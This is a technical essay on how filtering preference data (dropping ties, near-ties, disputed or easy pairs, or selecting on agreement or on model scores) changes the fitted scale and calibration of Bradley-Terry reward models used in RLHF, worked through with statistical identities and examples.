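# Does removing easy and tied comparisons distort the scale of a reward model?

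## What does the scale of a reward model mean, and which pairs are removed before training?

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers of language models use it as a stand-in for human judgment. People, or language models acting as judges, compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns scores from those comparisons. The scores then guide the training of the language model itself. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it between an earlier training stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and a newer one that uses problems whose answers a program can check.

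Developers use the scores in two main ways. They can generate several responses to a prompt and keep the highest-scoring one, as Meta did with 10 to 30 responses per prompt for the models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). They can also use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score higher. Either way, the reward model has to score responses that no judge has compared.

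Developers usually remove ties, disputed pairs, or pairs with an obvious winner before training a reward model. This may change the size of the model's scores as well as their accuracy.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a judge prefers A as

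P(A over B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

The margin, s(A) − s(B), is the log-odds that A wins, which is the natural logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. A margin of 0 means an even split, a margin of 1 means that 73% of judgments favour A, and a margin of 3 means that 95% do.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The Bradley-Terry loss for each pair is −log σ(m), where m is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. If 73% of judges prefer A and the model scores A higher than B by 1, the loss is 0.31 when the recorded judge chose A and 1.31 when the judge chose B, or 0.58 on average. The average loss would be 0.69 with a margin of 0 and 0.86 with a margin of 3. If m is instead A's score minus B's, the average loss has slope σ(m) − p, where p is the share of judges who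 prefer A, so it is lowest when the predicted probability σ(m) equals p. The minority votes for B keep the margin from growing too large.

A response in a preference dataset usually appears in one comparison with one label, whereas a competitor in a chess league or chatbot arena plays many times. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that this is far too little data to estimate a separate score for each response. The reward model instead computes scores from features of the text, so similar pairs share information. On a single labelled pair, the loss keeps falling as the margin between the two scores grows. Only contrary labels on similar pairs limit this growth, so the margin can keep growing if a developer removes them.

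### What the comparisons determine

Adding the same number to the score of every response to a prompt does not change the margins between those scores, so the predicted probabilities stay the same. The number can differ from prompt to prompt, because developers normally compare only responses to the same prompt. If a response to one prompt scores 4 and a response to another scores 2, the scores therefore do not show which response is better.

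Multiplying every score by a positive constant changes the model's predictions but keeps the ranking of the responses. Doubling every score turns a margin of 1 into 2, which raises the prediction from 73% to 88%, and a margin of 3 into 6, which raises it from 95% to 99.8%. Halving the original scores lowers the same two predictions to 62% and 82%.

The right multiple depends on how inconsistent the judges are. In the model Sun and colleagues describe, each response has a fixed utility, each judge perceives it with some error, and the judge picks whichever response seems better. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. With errors of size b, the probability of choosing A over B is σ((u(A) − u(B)) / b), so only the ratio of the utility difference to b can be estimated from the choices. Suppose A's utility is 2 units higher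 than B's. Careful judges with b = 1 produce a margin of 2 and choose A 88% of the time, while hasty judges with b = 2 produce a margin of 1 for the same responses and choose A 73% of the time. A margin is therefore measured in units of judge noise, and it has a correct value only for a given population of judges working under given instructions.

The true margin between two responses is the log-odds that those judges prefer one to the other. The scale of a reward model is the ratio of its fitted margins to the true ones, so a scale of 1 is correct.

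The doubling example showed that a reward model can order responses correctly and still have the wrong scale. A model can also have roughly the correct scale and get some of the order wrong. If the true margin between two responses is 0.1 and the fitted margin is −0.1, the model ranks the wrong response first, but its predicted probability is off by only five percentage points. And a model can reproduce every margin within the range of its training pairs and still give wrong scores to responses much better or worse than any in those pairs. Evidence that a model has the correct order, the correct scale or correct scores beyond the training range is therefore weak evidence that it has the other two.

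The scale of a reward model matters when training combines the reward with a penalty for drifting away from the original model, because the size of the reward differences then determines how much drift is worthwhile. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only the correct order, since any increasing transformation of the scores leaves the best response on top. Their argument holds for picking the best of several responses, but not for training with such a penalty.

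A related property is calibration, the agreement between predicted preference probabilities and observed preference frequencies. When a calibrated model gives one response a 73% chance of being preferred, judges choose that response in 73% of such pairs. A model is overconfident if its scale is too large and underconfident if its scale is too small. A model can be calibrated without being useful. If it gave every response the same score, it would predict 50% for every pair, and it would be perfectly calibrated as long as the responses were in random order.

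In a Bradley-Terry reward model, the margin between two scores represents a probability, which a developer can check against comparisons held back from training. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) includes the complaint that these models' scores are uncalibrated and lack a probabilistic interpretation, which is right about a single score but too strong about a margin.

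### What developers remove

The pairs most often removed are those with no clear winner. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta asked annotators to grade how much better the preferred response was on a four-level scale. It trained its helpfulness reward model on all of its own helpfulness comparisons, using a loss modified to favor wider score margins on clearer pairs. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, the model agreed with the annotators on 80.7% of "significantly better" pairs, 67.5% of "better" pairs, 60.9% of "slightly better" pairs and 54.7% of "negligibly better / unsure" pairs, the last being close to the 50% expected by chance.

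A year later, Meta's annotators for Llama 3 again used four levels, but the team kept only the pairs marked "significantly better" or "better". It discarded the "slightly better" and "marginally better" pairs as samples with similar responses, the only reason *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives alongside the rule. The rule applied both to the reward model and to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The previous year's accuracy figures suggest why a team might see little value in the discarded pairs.

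Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets come with a fuller explanation. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, offered annotators no way to record a tie, only a way to reject both responses as invalid. They wanted to discourage fence-sitting. Three to five people graded each pair from −3 to 3, with no zero. The team kept the three grades closest to each other, averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. Two filters followed:

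- It dropped 10% of the tasks because even the three closest grades spread over more than two points, so that no one could estimate the preference with confidence.
- It dropped the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero, such as a pair graded −1, −1 and 1, on the ground that low-confidence preferences might add noise.

That left 7,118 pairs. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, rose from 0.489 for the raw grades to 0.843 after the outlier and spread filters, and to 0.878 after the zeros were removed. Wang and colleagues take this rise as a sign that the data are reliable. But part of it is automatic, because discarding the most discordant grades makes the rest agree better. The filters hid some of the judges' inconsistency from the training set without making the judges more consistent.

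The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, has more than 40,000 samples and follows the same procedure. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attribute large disagreements to overly subjective tasks or to annotators who missed something important. They publish the pairs that average to zero but leave them out of reward model training. Grades cluster near −2 and 2 in the general, science and coding subsets but near zero in the multilingual subset, so this rule excludes a larger share of the multilingual pairs. A different vendor supplied the multilingual annotators, and the team suspects that the vendors may have trained people to give stronger or more hedged verdicts. If so, "slightly better" does not mean the same margin throughout the dataset.

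Rating responses individually produces a different kind of tie. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, had GPT-4 score four responses to each of 63,967 prompts. Four responses make six pairs per prompt, or 383,802 in all, but the dataset counts only 340,025. Equal scores would explain the missing 11%, since they leave no chosen response. But equal scores don't always mean a real tie. In the HelpSteer2 data, when annotators compared responses directly, they had a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

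Some developers avoid close pairs by choosing responses whose scores are far apart. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) built most of their training set from synthetic data in which another reward model had scored five responses per prompt. The highest-scoring response became the winner and the lowest the loser. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) split UltraFeedback into three parts by score gap and found that DPO on the pairs with the widest gaps gave faster convergence, larger reward margins and higher win rates. But the paper argues against simply discarding the small-gap pairs.

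Other filters remove pairs whose labels disagree with a model's scores. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, ran a separate reward model over five open DPO datasets and found that in four of them its ranking matched the recorded choice in only 70 to 80% of pairs. They concluded that wrongly ordered pairs are common, and they built a new mixture partly by selecting pairs in which the reward model scored the chosen response higher. The disagreement could also reflect real differences in preference between annotators. If a typical pair had a true margin of 1, a perfect reward model's ranking would differ from 27% of individual labels, even if every label recorded an honest preference.

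*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the largest filter of this type, keeping 26 million of 40 million pairs. The team could keep a pair without further checks if their current reward model agreed with its label, and they asked language models to decide if it disagreed. Another check required agreement with a reward model trained on human-verified comparisons. The team then took pairs from the discarded pool, swapped winner and loser, and added them back. The average score of their 8-billion-parameter model over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. This suggests that many of the discarded labels were probably errors, but where the judges were really split, a swap turns a dissenting vote into another vote for the majority.

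Developers also remove pairs in which the winner is obvious. For the safety part of the earlier Skywork dataset, Liu and colleagues found that a preliminary reward model already favoured the right response in most of the non-adversarial pairs. They expected little benefit from further training on these, so they excluded them. They did the opposite with the adversarial pairs, keeping only those that the previous model had classified correctly, because the full set had damaged its general performance. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Nvidia's developers instead tried to avoid creating easy pairs. They took bad responses from a stronger language model and good ones from a weaker model, because they feared the responses would otherwise be too easy to tell apart.

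Two methods from 2026 also select hard examples. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* runs four vision-language models on each prompt and keeps only the prompts on which they disagree. *DEFT* ranks examples by a reward computed before training and keeps the lowest-scoring subset, on the theory that difficult examples carry the most information about preferences.

Public documents don't always make clear which pairs were removed before training. Meta also pruned data by quality and difficulty for Llama 3, but the survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found it unclear whether this included the reward model's data. Meta describes using the difficulty tags on prompts for supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that the reward model's data was not pruned this way. For Llama 4, the survey found only a vague mention of classifiers that help select high-quality prompts and responses.

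### Which filters depend on the label

The effect of these filters on the scale depends more on what information they use than on the stated reasons for them (noise, subjectivity, wasted effort). If 100 judgments of one pair split 73 for A and 27 for B, discarding half of them at random still leaves about 73% for A. If a developer instead discards the 27 as errors, 100% of the remaining judgments favor A, and no finite margin fits the data best.

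A label-blind filter keeps or drops a pair without using the preference label that the model will train on. A label-dependent filter uses that label or something related to it, such as a strength grade. Meta's rule for Llama 3 is label-dependent, even though it treats a strong vote for A and a strong vote for B alike. A judge's error must outweigh the real difference between two responses before the judge prefers the worse one, so votes for the worse response will more often be weak, and the rule discards them at a higher rate.

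Adaptive selection means choosing the next pairs to compare based on the answers already collected for the same items, as when a tournament matches players with similar records. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues retrieved similar new pairs for each human-verified pair. They retrieved up to eight if the reward model ranked the verified pair wrongly, three if it gave the right response a 73% probability of being better, and one if it gave it 95%. The new pairs resembled the old ones but didn't share their responses, so this is adaptive selection in a looser sense.

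| Practice | Source | What becomes rarer | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep prompts on which several models disagree | *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* | Prompts with one shared answer | Label-blind |
| Exclude the non-adversarial safety pairs as a group | Liu and colleagues, 2024 | Mostly obvious pairs | Label-blind for any single pair |
| Keep only the two strongest grades | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Near-tied pairs, weak dissent | Label-dependent |
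| Drop averages that round to zero | Wang and colleagues, 2024 | Near-tied and disputed pairs | Label-dependent |
| Match the best of five responses with the worst | Liu and colleagues, 2024 | Near-tied pairs | Label-dependent |
| Keep labels that a reward model supports | Djuhera and colleagues | Errors and minority votes | Label-dependent |
| Fetch pairs like those the model misjudges | Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Obvious pairs | Adaptive |

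Pairing the best of five responses with the worst is an extreme case. The same scores select the pair and determine its label, and the scoring model would give the same label every time, so the labels contain no judge noise for the reward model's scale to measure.

The developers defend their choices mainly by citing accuracy. On RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model scores the preferred response higher, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 91.8 after training on all 378,000 Skywork candidates and 92.5 after training on the filtered 80,000. This accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so multiplying every score by ten would not change either number.

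An easy pair, in which one response is obviously better, has a true margin far from zero, while a near-tied pair has one close to zero. Removing near-ties therefore keeps the two outer parts of the range of margins, and removing obvious pairs keeps the middle. An easy prompt can still produce a near-tied pair, because several models may all give the same correct answer. The question is whether each kind of removal stretches the fitted margins, shrinks them or leaves them alone, whether the predicted probabilities still match the judges' preferences, and what scores the model then gives to responses outside the range that the filter left.

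## When does removing pairs leave the fitted scale unbiased?

Suppose the Bradley-Terry model is true, so judges prefer response A to response B with probability p = σ(m), where m is the true margin. A filter's effect on this pair then depends on the probability k_A that the developer keeps the pair if the judge chose A, and the probability k_B that the developer keeps it if the judge chose B.

A vote for A enters the training set with probability p × k_A, and a vote for B with probability (1 − p) × k_B. The ratio of these two products is the odds that A won among the kept pairs. Taking the logarithm gives

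log-odds of A among kept pairs = m + log(k_A / k_B).

Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, derive the same identity for logistic regression in general and point out that it still holds when the selection differs between inputs, so it covers filters that treat every pair differently. The added term, log(k_A / k_B), is the filter's offset for that pair.

On a pair with a true margin of 1, 73 of 100 judges choose A. If the developer keeps every vote for A and half the votes for B, the offset is log 2, or 0.69. The margin fitted to the kept votes is 1.69, and the predicted preference for A rises from 73% to 84%.

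### Filters that ignore the label

A label-blind filter makes k_A and k_B equal for every pair. It may keep 90% of near-tied pairs and no obvious ones, but for any pair it sometimes keeps, the remaining votes split between A and B in the same proportion as before filtering.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) give a more general version of this result. They show that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of prediction errors, one for each pair. Each error is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between two probability distributions and is zero only when they match. The weights are the comparison distribution, which is how often each pair appears, whichever response won. A label-blind filter changes only the weights. If the reward model is flexible enough to match the judges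 on every pair, it can bring all the errors to zero at once, whatever the weights are.

This guarantee covers only the pairs that remain in the data. The reward model's margins on the removed pairs come from what it has learned about features of the text. Suppose the score is w times a single feature, such as the number of correct steps in a proof, and the true value of w is 1. Judges choose A in 62% of pairs where the feature differs by 0.5 and in 73% where it differs by 1. Either percentage is enough to show that w is 1, so the reward model learns the right scale and predicts 95% for a pair that differs by 3, even though the developer removed every such pair.

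The argument requires a lot of data, because small samples produce a bias of their own, judges who follow the logistic curve even on obvious pairs, and a reward model that can take into account whatever the filter used. Suppose the last condition fails because the model cannot tell two equally common kinds of pair apart. Judges prefer A 90% of the time in one kind and 50% in the other, or 70% overall. A developer drops the evenly split kind as ambiguous without looking at the training labels. A wins 90% of the remaining votes, and the fitted margin rises from 0.85 to 2.20. That margin is correct for the pairs that remain, but the model will also give it to new pairs of the ambiguous kind. In terms of the identity, the filter kept 64% of the votes for A and only 17% of the votes for B, averaged over pairs that look alike to the model.

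Epidemiologists face the same problem when participants leave questions unanswered. *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* (Hughes, Heron and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical study of teenage cannabis use and later self-harm. If the mother's substance use affects both the risk of self-harm and whether the teenager answers the cannabis question, dropping the incomplete records biases the result. Adding the mother's substance use to the regression removes the bias.

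Reward models may often be unable to tell which pairs people will dispute. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that Bradley-Terry reward models predicted similar score differences for disputed pairs and for pairs with high agreement, even when the models had trained on every annotator's label separately. The text of a disputed pair may give little sign that people will dispute it, or the models may have failed to learn the signs. In both cases, dropping disputed pairs would probably increase the score differences that the model predicts for similar new pairs.

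### Filters based on annotators' agreement

Suppose three annotators judge each pair independently, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. If one annotator chose A, the pair is kept only when the other two also choose A, so k_A = p². Likewise, k_B = (1 − p)². The offset is 2 log(p / (1 − p)), twice the true margin m, so the log-odds among kept pairs are 3m.

Every margin triples if the developer keeps only the pairs on which all three annotators agree. When 70% of annotators prefer A, all three choose A with probability 0.343 and B with probability 0.027. The developer therefore keeps 37% of such pairs, and 93% of those favour A. With five annotators, the margins would be five times too large.

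Tripling every score triples every margin, so the tripled margins are still differences between scores. A Bradley-Terry model therefore fits the filtered data perfectly, and its predictions also match any held-out pairs that went through the same filter, so neither check can reveal the wrong scale. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry model also holds exactly when a developer draws the chosen responses from one source and the rejected responses independently from another, which makes a good fit even weaker evidence that the scale is right. In that case, a response's score is the logarithm of how many times likelier the first source is to produce it than the second, and doesn't depend on any judge's inconsistency.

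*Omni-Reward* (2025) used a filter of this type when it removed 15% of its samples because the annotators could not reach a consensus on the better output. The filtered data is a benchmark, so the filter distorts a test set and not a reward model. If consensus meant that independent votes agreed, a reward model with the correct scale would look underconfident on that test set.

A developer can select for agreement without biasing the fitted scale if the votes used for selection are separate from those used as training labels. Two annotators decide whether a pair stays, and a third supplies the training label. The chance of keeping the pair is then the same whichever way the third annotator votes.

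Taking a majority vote keeps every pair but discards the dissenting votes. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) analysed this practice in *How many labelers do you have?*, assuming that all labellers follow the same logistic model. Training on all the labels recovers the true scale. For normally distributed inputs, training on the majority label inflates the scale by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of labellers. With three annotators, the margin grows by half on near-tied pairs and nearly doubles on very obvious ones.

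Cheng and colleagues also found that if the assumed model of the labellers is wrong, the estimated direction keeps improving with more labellers when training uses the majority label, but not when it uses all the labels. This direction determines the order of the responses. Training on the majority label still inflates the scale.

The opposite filter keeps only the pairs on which the annotators split two to one. A developer might want these because they are the difficult cases. The majority favours A in a fraction p of such pairs, since the probabilities of the two kinds of split are 3p²(1 − p) and 3p(1 − p)². If the developer trains on all three labels, A receives two-thirds of the votes in those pairs and one-third in the rest, so its overall share is

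(2/3)p + (1/3)(1 − p) = (1 + p)/3.

This share never exceeds two-thirds, even if nearly every judge in the population prefers A, so the fitted margin never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. The fitted margin is about a third of the true one on near-tied pairs, and a smaller fraction on more obvious pairs. For example, a 90% preference, with a true margin of 2.20, is fitted as 63%, with a margin of 0.55.

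The same pairs give the correct scale if the developer trains on the majority label alone, because that label favours A with probability p. So working out the scale requires knowing which labels the developer used as well as which pairs they kept.

| Judges who prefer A | Unanimous pairs only | Majority label, all pairs | 2–1 splits, all labels | 2–1 splits, majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
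| 60% | 77% | 65% | 53% | 60% |
| 70% | 93% | 78% | 57% | 70% |
| 80% | 98% | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 97% | 63% | 90% |

Training on all the labels from split pairs can also produce data that do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, even when the judges' votes fit it exactly. Suppose A beats B by a true margin of 2, and B beats C by 2, so that A beats C by 4. The kept votes imply margins of 0.52, 0.52 and 0.67. No set of scores can produce all three, because the margin between A and C has to be the sum of the other two, 1.04, so the reward model can only fit them approximately.

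### Filters based on another model's scores

Some developers score both responses with an existing model and keep the pairs with a small gap between the scores, because they think these pairs are harder and more useful for training. The effect on the scale depends on whether the rule uses only the absolute size of the gap or also its sign.

A rule on the absolute gap drops a pair when the two scores differ by more than some threshold, whichever response won. It is label-blind as long as the scoring model did not train on the same labels. (If it did, it may have memorised some of them, and the gap would carry traces of the label.)

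A developer who filters on the signed gap subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and keeps the pair if the result is below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the scoring model rates A higher than B by 3. The developer drops the pair if the judge chose A, because the signed gap is 3, and keeps it if the judge chose B, because the signed gap is −3. When A's score exceeds B's by more than the threshold, the only pairs left are therefore those where the judge chose B, so k_A is 0, k_B is 1, and the offset is minus infinity.

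A few upsets can badly distort the fitted scale. Suppose 1,000 pairs have a true margin of 0.5, another 1,000 have a true margin of 3, and the scoring model gets every margin right. With a threshold of 1, the signed rule keeps all the narrow pairs, of which A won 622, and only 47 of the wide pairs, all won by B. If the reward model can only multiply the true margins by a common factor, the best-fitting factor is about −0.06. The 47 upsets outweigh the other 1,000 pairs because a pair's effect on the factor is proportional to its margin, and their margins are six times as wide. The absolute rule would drop all the wide pairs, and the factor would be 1.

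A more flexible reward model could limit the distortion to pairs beyond the threshold, and errors in the scoring model would make the cut-off less sharp. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) keeps the tenth of pairs with the lowest signed gap. If a developer's scoring model disagreed with the labels on 20 to 30% of pairs, as in most of the datasets that Djuhera and colleagues examined, it would disagree with the label on every pair in that tenth. Training on those pairs would not necessarily teach the wrong order, since in some of them the label is right and the scoring model is wrong.

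### Selection on predictors and selection on outcomes

In statistical terms, a reward model is a logistic regression whose predictors are the features of the two responses and whose outcome is which one won. Hughes and colleagues explain that selecting on the predictors does not bias the slope, which is how strongly the outcome depends on a predictor, in either linear or logistic regression, provided the model is correct. Removing obvious pairs without looking at the labels is selection on the predictors. They also explain that selecting on the outcome generally biases the slope in linear regression but leaves it unbiased in logistic regression.

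Epidemiologists rely on this property of logistic regression when they study rare diseases. In case-control sampling, they recruit most people with the disease (the cases) but only a small fraction of those without it (the controls). Suppose the disease affects 1% of people without some exposure and 2% of people with it, and the researchers take every case but only 1% of the controls. The odds of disease in their sample are 100 times too high in both groups, but the ratio between the groups' odds is still about 2, so the estimated effect of the exposure is correct. The sampling adds log 100, about 4.6, to everyone's log-odds, which changes only the intercept, the constant term of the regression.

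The same correction appears in *Spatial modeling of randomly acquired characteristics on outsoles* (2019), a forensic study of accidental marks on shoe soles. The study sampled areas with marks and areas without them at different rates. This left the effects of location unchanged and shifted the intercept by the logarithm of the ratio of the two rates.

This works only if the logistic model is correct. In a fictitious example from Fithian and Hastie, oatmeal raises the risk of a rare disease in people with a family history of it and lowers the risk in everyone else, but the regression allows for only one effect of oatmeal. The estimated effect in the full population is 1.4 in log-odds, so oatmeal looks harmful. In a sample with equal numbers of cases and controls, the estimate is −0.83, so oatmeal looks protective. Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter (2015), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation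 of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*, expect the bias to be small when the model is only slightly wrong.

A standard reward model has no intercept, because identical responses must get a margin of zero. Some paired-comparison models in sport do have one. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) describes a version of the Bradley-Terry model for chess that adds a constant to the log-odds of the player with the white pieces. The equivalent for preference data would be an advantage for the response the judge saw first.

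That suggests selection on the outcome could be harmless if it depended only on the winner's position. For example, a developer might keep every pair in which the first response shown won, and half of those in which the second won. This adds log 2 to the log-odds of the first response winning, which a term for position would absorb. If the order was random, the reward model would not need that term. Given two responses A and B, each would have come first half the time, so the developer would keep 75% of the votes for each on average.

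### Why the reassurance fails for most preference filters

Developers' filters usually depend, directly or indirectly, on whether the better response won and how much better it is, rather than on whether the first or second response won. The offset therefore varies from pair to pair, and a single constant cannot correct for it.

The filter's effect depends on how the offset varies with the true margin, m. If the offset grows in proportion to m, the filter changes only the scale. This happens with unanimous pairs, where adding an offset of 2m to m gives a scale of 3. If the offset has the opposite sign and grows until it cancels nearly all of the margin, as with the votes from split pairs, the fitted margins level off, so a scale that seems tolerable on near-tied pairs is much too small on obvious ones.

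Bartlett and colleagues state that selection that depends on both the predictor and the outcome usually biases the slope, except when the chance of keeping a record is the product of two factors, one that depends on the predictor and one that depends on the outcome. With preference data, a developer could meet this condition by dropping most of the obvious pairs and separately dropping half the pairs in which the second response shown won. The factor for obviousness appears in both k_A and k_B, so it cancels from their ratio. The unanimity and signed-gap rules do not meet the condition, because under both rules the label's effect on the chance of keeping a pair depends on how far apart the responses are.

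Even strong dependence on both can be corrected if the developer knows k_A and k_B and neither is zero. Fithian and Hastie designed a filter that relies on this. A preliminary model predicts each outcome, and the filter keeps each record with a probability equal to the prediction error, so it favours surprising labels much as the signed-gap rule does. Applied to 1,000 pairs with a true margin of 3 and an accurate preliminary model, it would keep 4.7% of the 953 votes for A and 95.3% of the 47 votes for B, or about 45 of each. The kept votes have log-odds of zero, but the filter's offset is known to be −3, so adding 3 recovers the true margin. When the logistic model is correct and the preliminary model is accurate and independent of the data, the final estimate has exactly twice the variance of one from the full dataset, however few records are kept. The signed-gap rule can't be corrected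 this way, because beyond the threshold it discards every vote for the favourite.

Strength grades raise a further problem. Cornish, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome*, studied yes-or-no outcomes derived from a continuous measure, such as a diagnosis of depression based on a symptom score. If people with worse symptoms are less likely to respond, selection depends on the score and not just on the diagnosis, and logistic regression is no longer protected from bias. In their calculations, the bias was small when the score had a weak effect on who responded. In simulations where the effect of the score also differed between exposed and unexposed people, the error in the estimated log odds ratio rose from 7% with a fifth of the outcomes missing to 34% with four-fifths missing.

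A preference label also depends on a continuous quantity, the difference in quality that the judge perceived, and a strength grade roughly measures that difference. A rule such as Meta's for Llama 3, which kept only pairs with the two strongest of four grades, therefore selects on the quantity behind the label. Cornish and colleagues found that the bias is usually small, but this is little reassurance for such a rule. In their cases of weak selection, a worse score only slightly lowered the chance of a response. Under Meta's rule, the chance of keeping a pair jumps from zero to one between "slightly better" and "better".

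## What does dropping tied and near-tied pairs do to the margins?

Dropping near-tied pairs without looking at the training labels does not change the scale of a sufficiently flexible reward model. Dropping ties is different because a tie is one of the answers a judge can give. The effect depends on what leads a judge to declare a tie, which the two classical models of ties, from 1967 and 1970, describe differently.

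### Two models of ties

Davidson's model of 1970 gives each response a strength, a = e^s(A) and b = e^s(B), and sets the chances of the three outcomes in the proportions

A wins : B wins : tie = a : b : δ√(ab).

The parameter δ controls how common ties are. Two equally strong responses tie with probability δ / (2 + δ), or one time in three if δ is 1. Among the decided votes, the odds of A are a/b, whatever the value of δ. The Bradley-Terry formula therefore holds exactly when the outcome is not a tie, which Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) list among the model's known properties in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*. Dropping ties reduces the developer's data but leaves the scale at 1.

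Davidson designed his model to have this property. He started from Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options don't depend on what other options are available, and added the requirement that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning.

Rao and Kupper's model of 1967 starts from the limits of perception. A judge perceives the true margin D plus some logistic noise, and declares a tie if the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold in either direction. If t is the exponential of that threshold, then

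P(A wins) = e^D / (e^D + t) and P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + t e^D),

and the remaining probability goes to ties. Equally good responses tie with probability (t − 1) / (t + 1), which is again one in three if t is 2. Dividing one chance of winning by the other gives

log-odds of A among decided votes = D + log((1 + t e^D) / (e^D + t)).

The second term is the filter's offset, as defined in the previous section. Suppose t is 2, D is 1 and 1,000 judges compare A with B. On average, 576 choose A, 155 choose B and 269 declare a tie. If ties weren't allowed and each judge chose whichever seemed better, even slightly, 731 would choose A and 269 would choose B. Dropping ties therefore removes 21% of the judges who leaned towards A and 42% of those who leaned towards B. This raises A's share of the votes from 73% to 79%, and the fitted margin is 1.31 instead of 1.

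Dropping ties multiplies small margins by 2t / (t + 1), which is 1.33 when t is 2 and is always less than 2. It adds at most log t to large margins, or 0.69 when t is 2, so the relative distortion shrinks as the margin grows. The order of the responses does not change.

The same formula applies to rules that keep only strong grades. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) describes graded labels with an ordered logit model, which has one threshold for each step up in grade. If judges behave this way, keeping only the votes marked "better" or "significantly better", as Meta did for Llama 3, is equivalent to dropping ties with a higher threshold. If judges give one of two equally good responses such a grade a third of the time, t is 5, and a true margin of 1 becomes 1.64.

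### Ties as half wins

A developer can keep the ties by giving each response half a win. Chess tournaments score draws this way, and so did earlier rankings of language models in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on pairs of answers (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024, *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*).

Half wins shrink the margins under both models. In the example with 1,000 judges, A scores 576 plus half of 269, or 710, and the fitted margin is 0.90. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derive the general formula for Rao and Kupper's model:

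fitted margin = D + log((2t + (1 + t²)e^(−D)) / (1 + t² + 2t e^(−D))).

The loss is at most log((1 + t²) / 2t), or 0.22 when t = 2. The table compares the two treatments when equally good responses tie a third of the time.

| True margin | Davidson, ties dropped | Davidson, half wins | Rao-Kupper, ties dropped | Rao-Kupper, half wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.31 | 0.90 |
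| 2 | 2.00 | 1.31 | 2.52 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.93 | 3.62 | 2.80 |

Liu, Ge and Zhu address datasets that offer no tie option. They assume that judges who see no difference pick a response at random, which produces the same frequencies as counting each tie as half a win for each response, and they call the resulting shrinkage a bias. That label is debatable, because if judges do guess, they choose A 71% of the time, and a margin of 0.90 correctly predicts that rate. The margin is too small only as a measure of the difference in quality between the responses.

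Under Davidson's model the shrinkage can be worse. If half of all comparisons between equals end in a tie (δ = 2), counting each tie as half a win for each side cuts every margin exactly in half. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) finds that the Elo system's treatment of draws is equivalent to Davidson's model with δ = 2, up to a scale factor.

Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, compares two chess matches. In the first, one player wins 48 games and loses 24, with no draws. In the second, the record is 32 wins, 8 losses and 32 draws, so the score is again 48 to 24 if each draw counts as half a win. Counting draws this way gives a margin of 0.69 in both matches. Davidson's model gives 0.69 for the first match and 1.39 for the second, because its margin for two players in isolation depends only on the ratio of wins to losses.

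Edwards thinks this is a flaw, since frequent draws suggest that two players are close in strength. He prefers to estimate the strengths from the half-win scores before estimating how prone the players are to draw. Davidson's model does use the draws when it covers many players at once. Firth and colleagues explain that fitting it requires each player's wins plus half their ties, and the total number of ties. When every pair of players meets equally often, ranking the players by their half-win totals gives the same order as Davidson's model, but the scale also depends on the number of ties.

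### What data would tell the models apart

The tie rate seems the natural way to distinguish Davidson's model from Rao and Kupper's. Suppose again that equally good responses tie a third of the time. On pairs where 95% of the decided votes favour one response, Davidson's model predicts 18% ties and Rao and Kupper's predicts 11%. A few hundred judgments on such pairs would be enough to detect the difference.

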